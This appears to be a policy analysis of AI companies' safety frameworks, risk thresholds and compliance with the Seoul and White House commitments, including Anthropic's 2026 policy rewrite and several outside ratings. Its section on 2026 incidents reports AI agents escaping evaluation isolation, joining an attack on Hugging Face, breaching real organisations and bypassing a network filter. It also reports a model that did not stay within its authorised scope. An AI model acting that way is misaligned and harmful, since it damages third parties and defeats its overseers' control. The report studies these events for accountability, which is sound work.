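These levels don't match, although they look similar. For example, an expert might use a model to develop a new agent that is as dangerous as anthrax but doesn't spread from person to person. This could well be Critical at OpenAI, whose example for that level is a new agent comparable to those that American health authorities put in their most dangerous class. At Anthropic, it might fall between the two levels, because the agent is new but its effects would be less severe than a pandemic.

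Companies also compare their models against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI. Amazon uses other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search, so its baseline changes as those tools improve.

The company makes the final decision. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds.

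Anthropic's 2026 list has no cyber threshold. In the 2025 version that METR quotes, Anthropic explained that it needed to investigate hacking abilities further before it could set one. The most prominent threshold decision of 2026, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was therefore about a cyber threshold, which Anthropic's framework doesn't have.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a goal.

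*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that Astra had come close to OpenAI's Critical level and that the company was rewriting its framework. OpenAI had also added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 percent. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

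So OpenAI could still release a model rated "Critical", but it needed safeguards during development as well as before release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and defences against misuse after release.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Version 2 of the framework treats such behaviour mainly as a research topic and sets no High or Critical level for it. A capability threshold can miss a model that is no better at hacking than its predecessor but is more likely to exceed its authorised scope.

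### Anthropic's determinations on weapons

In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, Anthropic calls the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and the threshold for new ones CB-2.

In the post explaining its February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for known weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. In the meantime, it keeps the stronger safeguards on as a precaution. This seems the right way to treat an unclear result, although it leaves Anthropic with weak evidence for persuading others to do the same.

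The CB-2 verdict is more debatable. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The corresponding threshold in its 2025 policy was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The June finding comes quite close to that wording but doesn't meet the current definition, which requires the model to be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

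Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons on 26 May, about two weeks before it published the verdict, according to its log of policy changes. It said the new wording tracks the threat better, which may be true, since "replace a specialist" is easier to picture than "substantially uplift". The company also publishes marked-up comparisons of its policy versions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists the revision among the changes since the previous report. Outsiders can therefore see that the threshold changed, but they can't easily tell whether the verdict would have been different under the old one.

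### Anthropic's determination on AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to measure even a numerical limit. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI, and further acceleration seems likely.

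Twice the pace means as much progress in one year as developers previously made in two. In the policy's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and use it 3 times as efficiently, for a 9-fold increase. Fitting two such years into one would give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase. Doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. Employees with access to the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. But benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at only 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes the limit of 2, the measurement can't show whether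 Anthropic has reached it.

Anthropic also adjusted the definition twice. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of progress, not productivity. In July it added that the threshold is not met if progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would be much slower without AI. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the system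 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, still places that model below the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses a single model, while the filing describes the company's direction.

OpenAI would not have reached its Critical level at that pace. Its framework requires either a research agent with superhuman abilities or a new generation of models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The other company's threshold is a twofold speedup, rather than fivefold.

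### Clauses about competitors

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards because of what competitors do. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework allows this if another developer releases a model at a High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, admit the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

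If all 1,000 criminal groups in the invented example can already use a rival's equally capable model with no filter, the new model adds almost no damage, and filtering it would mostly inconvenience honest customers. A marginal risk threshold therefore loosens automatically when a rival releases such a model without safeguards. A company with a capability threshold has to write an explicit clause to get the same freedom, because that threshold doesn't depend on what rivals do.

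Every developer can use the same argument to weaken its safeguards, and the least careful one then sets the standard. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival limits how far standards fall but doesn't stop them from falling, since OpenAI could meet it with weak safeguards if the rival had none.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic made competitors far more central to its policy in February 2026. Until then, its main promise was unconditional. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to apply a matching set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail, applied level 3 to some models from May 2025, and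 left the higher levels largely undefined.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this system. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plans and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. The industry recommendation for automated research, for example, probably requires security one step below the top of a five-step scale from RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

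Anthropic also stopped listing specific safeguards for future models. It now says a developer should make a strong argument that its model is safe, by whatever means. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Once Anthropic judges that it has crossed the automated-research threshold, an outside reviewer must assess any report with significant redactions.

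Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal was to be at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

An appendix contains the remaining promises to delay:

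| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their safety |
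| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row covers what the other rows leave out. This situation is not in the appendix, and it may be the most likely one, because a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the duty in the second row. In April, Anthropic added a sentence, absent from the appendix in the original version 3.0, saying that it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so. It called the addition a clarification.

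Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. A company acting alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards that future models would need, and Anthropic cited RAND's finding that the highest security level is "currently not possible". If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels in a way that made compliance easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

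The argument from impossibility is weaker than it looks. The old policy required Anthropic to hold off on building certain models until it had adequate security, not to achieve perfect security, and any company can refrain from building a model. Anthropic could have met the standard, but not while staying at the frontier. In a list of criticisms that Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin makes the related complaint that the new version abandons the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. If that commitment had always depended on competitors, Anthropic could have said so in 2023.

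Amodei answered Calvin's broader criticism by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Anthropic can also argue that an honest, weaker policy is better than a strict one it would abandon under pressure. The collective action problem is real, as the prisoners' dilemma shows, but a company that says in advance that it may continue if its rivals do gives those rivals less reason to stop.

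Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also put off training its next model from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), and Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. He also described leading American companies as often only a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic lacked the clear lead that would have obliged it to wait. Slowing down counts in favour of the company's intentions, but it doesn't restore the commitment, because Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

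### Does the new policy fit paragraph IV?

Anthropic's old policy matched paragraph IV of the Seoul Commitments almost word for word. In that paragraph, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. Whether the new policy matches it too depends on which of Anthropic's limits count as thresholds under the Commitments.

If the thresholds are those in Anthropic's table, and the industry recommendations describe adequate mitigation, the company has openly declined to promise what paragraph IV requires. If the threshold is instead the overall judgement in each Risk Report that benefits justify risks, Anthropic can always comply, because it makes that judgement anew each time. But that threshold is hardly "pre-defined", and outsiders can't assess whether a model has crossed it.

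Anthropic's new policy fits the wording of paragraph IV only on a generous reading, and the old policy was much closer to the paragraph's purpose. The new policy provides for cases in which a model poses significant risk in absolute terms and the company goes ahead because its own contribution is relatively small. Read naturally, paragraph IV rules this out whenever the absolute risk is above the threshold. Anthropic can point out that signatories may define thresholds by any relevant factor and may change their approach if they explain why in public, which it did at length. As a check on arguments about competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing.

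### What a common threshold would need

To share a threshold, companies would have to define the same hazard, and "biological weapons" is too broad a category. A novice copying a known agent poses a different threat from a team of experts designing a new one, and a filter that stops the novice may not stop the experts. Companies would also have to agree on the scale of harm, since Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covers harm on the scale of a pandemic or worse, while OpenAI's Critical level could include less severe harm.

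Companies would also need to use the same measure. xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 can't be used to determine whether a model meets G42's description, because a refusal rate doesn't measure how useful the remaining answers are. A common measure might be the share of novices who complete a fixed set of tasks, with a rule about how certain the result must be.

Test conditions can change the result as much as the model does. In a hypothetical test, 30 percent of novices complete the tasks with a new model, 28 percent with the best rival model, 18 percent with an AI model from 2023 and 12 percent with the tools of 2021. The new model's gain is 2, 12 or 18 percentage points, depending on the baseline. If the limit were 15 points, only a company that used the 2021 baseline would have to act. For their results to be comparable, companies would also have to agree on whether to switch off the safeguards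 during the test and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's full abilities. Only seven of the twelve frameworks contain METR's element on the latter.

The hardest thing for companies to agree on is what a developer must do when a model crosses a threshold, because withholding a model means losing sales. Two companies could use the same test and agree that a model fails it, yet one could withhold the model while the other publishes a risk report and sells the model anyway. A common threshold would have to specify what a developer must do, for how long, and whether the duty lapses when a rival releases a similar model.

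## Whether the signatories kept their commitments

There are three separate questions about each signatory: whether it published a safety framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether the company follows it. For example, a company could publish a framework on time and follow all of it, even though the framework is too vague to require much. A company that published nothing could still test its models carefully.

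Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework by looking at its website. Experts need a standard to judge whether the framework is adequate, and they may disagree about what that standard should be. An outsider would need the company's test records and a chance to question its staff to find out whether it follows its framework. Few outsiders have either, so most of what they know about companies' conduct comes from the companies' own reports, from journalists and from accidents.

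### Who published a framework

In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted four published frameworks: Anthropic's (September 2023), OpenAI's (December 2023), Google DeepMind's (May 2024) and Magic's (July 2024). An early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has eleven. Naver published one of the other seven in June 2024, but the earlier count left it out. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline.

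Nine of the sixteen original signatories had a finished framework around the time of the Paris summit, and xAI had a draft. xAI published its final version in August 2025, six months late. Nvidia, which had signed only days before the deadline, published its framework later in 2025. By December 2025, the date of METR's last full count, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one.

| Headquarters | Published a framework | Did not |
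| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| Elsewhere | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute |

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices without providing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Samsung could argue that the commitments cover only frontier models and that a model small enough for a phone isn't one. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still hadn't published a framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It can't easily make Samsung's argument, because it competes with the leading developers. The institute,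 a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, also told Mistral to publish a full framework.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Meta and xAI had each published something but were still among the ten. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group also found risk thresholds vague across all the companies, so its grades reflect the quality of what companies published as well as whether they published it.

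### A rubric for judging adequacy

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a more systematic way to grade frameworks. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), and 21 indicators that make the criteria more specific. The table applies the criteria to Larch, the invented developer that limits the help its model gives novices to 15 percentage points on a written test.

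| Criterion | What the grader asks | What a grader might notice about Larch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | A written test may reveal little about whether a novice could do the laboratory work |
| Robustness | Does it account for uncertainty? | The 15-point limit has no margin of error |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Larch can recruit 100 novices without much trouble |
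| Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? | Larch assesses the risk itself and loses sales if it waits |
| Empowerment | Do the people who implement it have the power to do so? | Nobody outside management may be able to block a release |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | The limit is clear, but Larch should explain why it is 15 and not 5 |
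| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Outside testers examined the model, not the framework |

To judge credibility, for example, a grader looks for a clear causal path from the company's tests and thresholds to an acceptable level of risk. Alaga and colleagues say that following current best practice isn't enough. They suggest that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until somebody can formally verify that it is safe.

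Weak commitments can raise a framework's grades on some criteria and lower them on others. A company that promises almost nothing can easily keep its promises and probably will, so it could earn an A for both feasibility and compliance while its framework deserves an F for credibility. The rubric doesn't weight the criteria, a limitation that Alaga and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging the seven grades would partly reward the kind of shallow promises that worried Downs and colleagues.

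They also concede that many criteria are hard to measure, that graders may struggle to tell six quality levels apart, and that few people have the expertise to grade credibly. The list of criteria is probably incomplete, they add, and a poor grade doesn't show a company what to write instead. The sample grades in their paper don't describe real companies. They suggest three ways to grade real companies: a survey of independent researchers, a Delphi study in which graders discuss their reasons and then revise their grades, or an audit by someone with access to confidential information and key staff. Only the auditor would learn much about compliance and empowerment, since those depend on what happens inside the company.

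### SaferAI's ratings

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, and they took their criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

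- identifying risks;
- analysing them and setting limits;
- treating them with safeguards;
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

A framework could score on each criterion from 0 percent, if the company didn't mention the matter, to 100 percent. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the groups and another did governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

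The median framework scored 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational benchmark, so a score below 50 percent is not a failing grade. It would be surprising if an industry a few years old matched aviation, which has been learning from crashes for decades.

It is fairer to compare each company with what others already do. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 51 percent. On governance alone it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal without inventing anything, especially on governance, where the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. On analysing risks and setting limits,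 even the best provisions combined would score only 28 percent, which suggests that nobody in the industry has yet worked out how to do this well.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than behavior, so their scores can underrate a careful company with a thin framework and overrate one that ignores its own rules. They checked whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process would work, so a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them far too high. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The December scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and SaferAI's update of its public ratings in July 2026, so they are best read as an assessment of the first generation of frameworks.

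### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on more than their safety frameworks. Its summer 2026 index covers nine developers and has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, read the evidence and graded each company in the areas they knew. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

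The table puts the index beside SaferAI's ratings.

| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | Index: safety frameworks, July 2026 | Index: overall, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
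| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F (0.33) |

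Anthropic and OpenAI lead both lists, but this agreement is limited confirmation because the lists are not fully independent. Although the institute's own panel did the grading, the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The lists rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework describes concrete threat scenarios and plans for monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion. Google DeepMind does better when graders also count research and model reports.

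Small changes in the index shouldn't carry much weight. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is more substantial. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a B- in the summer edition, even though the company had dropped its unconditional promise to pause in between. The summer edition urges Anthropic to reverse that decision. The new policy was more detailed in other respects, and the panel had gained a member, but the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much dropping the promise affected the grade.

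Some of what the index measures has little to do with the Seoul Commitments. Companies gain or lose credit for military contracts, for answering the institute's own survey, and for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud hadn't published safety frameworks but still received a D- for them, largely because of the Chinese rules they operate under. The index is a reasonable guide to how experts who worry about extreme risks rank the developers, but it's a rather imprecise measure of whether a signatory kept its commitments. The institute also admits that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

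### How companies scored on the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, stayed closer to the wording of the commitments they assessed. They divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text, and looked for evidence that each of sixteen companies had met them. Fifteen of the companies had signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all. They agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest with their colleagues.

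The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored 13 percent, though it had only five months to publish anything.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as both 17 percent and 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent matches their detailed results. Of the 16 companies, eleven met none of the three indicators for this commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two each, so the remaining two companies must have met one each. The total is 8 out of a possible 48.

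A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, so the low score here doesn't show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. Describing defences in detail helps attackers, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The researchers reply, reasonably, that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

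High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, the highest of any commitment, but eight of the sixteen companies got full marks because they made no models that produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 84 percent. All sixteen got credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models.

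### Access and late reports

Disputes over conduct are harder to judge because someone first has to find out what a company did. In one of the earliest, Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not given the British AI Safety Institute access to their newest models before release, although leading companies had supported pre-release testing at Bletchley. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that this was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

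The Seoul Commitments came a month later, so these companies hadn't broken them. The commitments wouldn't have required access anyway, because they let each company decide whether a government tests its models. Later that year, the British and American institutes did test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but under separate agreements, so it's hard to credit the Seoul Commitments for those tests.

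Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a more direct accusation. Google made the model available in March 2025. It published a short safety report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April, and explained the initial lack of a report by calling the March release experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul Commitments (TIME, *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, 2025). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous checks, including by the British institute. But it said it had given the institute the model only after the March release.

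Google has a decent defence based on the wording of the commitments. The signatories promised in paragraph VII to be publicly transparent, and in their list of best practices to report what their models can do, but they set no date for either. The clause about sharing details with home governments gives Britain no claim to early access either, because Google's home government is American. Still, the parliamentarians have the better case when it comes to the purpose of the promise. A safety report is most useful while someone can still object to the release, and by the time Google published its report anyone could use the model. Calling the release "experimental" doesn't help Google much, because the text in AGORA requires risk assessment before deployment and makes no exception for experiments. Google says it did that assessment, but outsiders had to rely on its statement for several weeks.

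xAI's case is clearer. Stelling and colleagues report that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. It published one about six weeks later. They add that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for hacking in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published after the model's release, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI could say that a draft binds nobody. But paragraph IV is about "pre-defined" thresholds, and this sequence of events is more or less what the word should prevent.

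### The incidents of 2026

By 2026, concerns went beyond late documents, because AI agents that companies were testing or training had escaped and reached other people's systems.

The largest case was the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a hacking evaluation, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then contained the agents, paused part of its training for two weeks and began to rewrite its safety framework.

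Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April, the Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

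In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

It's surprisingly hard to name a Seoul paragraph that either company clearly broke.

| Paragraph | How it bears on the incidents | Likely defence |
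| --- | --- | --- |
| I: assess risks throughout a model's life | A test of hacking skills can itself be dangerous, so the company should assess the test as well as the model | Assessment during training is only "as appropriate" |
| III: describe mitigations | The isolation failed | The duty is to describe safeguards, not to guarantee that they work |
| IV: stop if risks exceed the threshold | An agent that breaks into real organisations may already pose an intolerable risk | The company's thresholds may not cover this behaviour |
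| V: monitor mitigations and add more if needed | Both companies found a failure and responded | The pauses are what the paragraph asks for |
| VI: assign sufficient resources | OpenAI had reportedly ignored staff concerns about security months earlier | The company decides what is sufficient |
| VII: be transparent | Anthropic disclosed some breaches more than three months after they happened | The text has no deadline |

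The companies look weakest on Paragraph I. They were running the evaluations that the commitments encourage, but so badly that they caused some of the harm those evaluations are supposed to prevent. The signatories wrote about the "foreseeable use and misuse" of models by people and didn't anticipate that testing a model could itself cause an accident.

Anthropic's disclosure should be judged from when it discovered the breaches, not when they happened. The commitments provide little basis for judging this. They don't require a company to notify a victim, and the only governments named in the clause on sharing non-public details are home governments and the bodies they appoint. No signatory has its headquarters in Australia, for example, so a company that is slow to tell the Australian government about an incident affecting Australians may be behaving badly without breaching any paragraph.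 Australia could count as a "trusted actor", but each company decides whom to trust.

### Companies that change the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a dangerous limit. Some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

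Revising a framework doesn't in itself breach the Seoul Commitments if the company publishes its reasons, as Anthropic did. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that had no clear justification. They note that without a log of changes, outsiders can't tell whether a company revised its framework because it learned something or because it was no longer willing to keep a difficult commitment. They conclude that frameworks currently work better for a company's own planning than for holding it to account. That seems right, and planning is a real use, but the governments in Seoul promoted the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

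### Did the promises change anything?

The commitments may still have done some good, even though eight of the twenty signatories missed the easiest duty, the frameworks are vague, and the companies with the best grades exposed strangers to their agents. The share of companies that keep a promise doesn't measure how much good it does. The White House promise on labelling had the highest score of all, but half of the companies met it without doing anything.

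The timing of the frameworks is fairly good evidence that the Seoul commitments had some effect, at least on when companies published. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI all published in the month of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. California's framework law and the European code of practice weren't yet final, so they can't have required publication, though some companies may have anticipated them.

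Among Chinese developers, signing made no visible difference to whether a company published a framework. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed but had not published one by December 2025, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which did not sign. American developers can't be usefully compared this way, because nearly every leading one signed. Magic published its framework in July 2024, months before it joined, so at least one company did so without having promised to.

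Careful companies may also be more willing to sign. Suppose that 80 percent of careful companies and 10 percent of careless ones would publish a framework anyway, and that all the careful companies sign and none of the careless ones do. Signatories would then publish eight times as often as the rest even if the promise had no effect. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than a year to publish their evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the promises.

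The simplest reason the effect of signing is hard to measure is that nobody recorded what the companies were doing beforehand. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did differently because of it. Such a report would still rely on the company's word, and a company that had changed nothing might find that awkward to admit.

There is even less evidence about whether the commitments changed companies' conduct. Companies wrote safety frameworks in the five months between Alaga and colleagues' count and the February 2025 deadline, and a written framework does make some later failures visible. For example, xAI could be accused of withholding evaluation results it had promised to share only because it had made that promise. Only people inside the companies are in a position to know whether any company tested a model longer, or held one back,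 because of what it signed in Seoul.

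## Summits, conferences and joint declarations by governments

While companies wrote their own frameworks, governments tried to agree on common rules. Between November 2023 and November 2026 they held four AI summits, set up a network of testing institutes and signed two further declarations. The table lists what each meeting added to a shared framework.

| Meeting | Result | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
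| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | A definition, and support for a scientific review |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement; plan for a network of institutes | Examples of severe risks, an aim of shared thresholds, and an institution |
| San Francisco, November 2024 | Research conference on safety frameworks | Advice on method |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Only a statement |
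| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration; developers' commitments | Only a statement, as far as severe risks are concerned |
| UN General Assembly, September 2026 | Call by 22 leaders for control of frontier AI | A proposal for an institution |
| Paris, November 2026 | Paris Call, which companies signed too | A plan for a common framework and a public store of test results |

### Bletchley and Seoul

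At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Campaigners repeat this phrase in the petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*. The governments defined frontier AI a little more broadly than the companies later did in Seoul, because they included narrow models that could cause harm and were as capable as the most advanced models. A model that can only design proteins could therefore qualify. The governments also backed the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

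Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. They planned to work out proposals with companies, civil society and academics in time for the next summit, in France, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Chinese representatives took part in the discussion, but China didn't sign.

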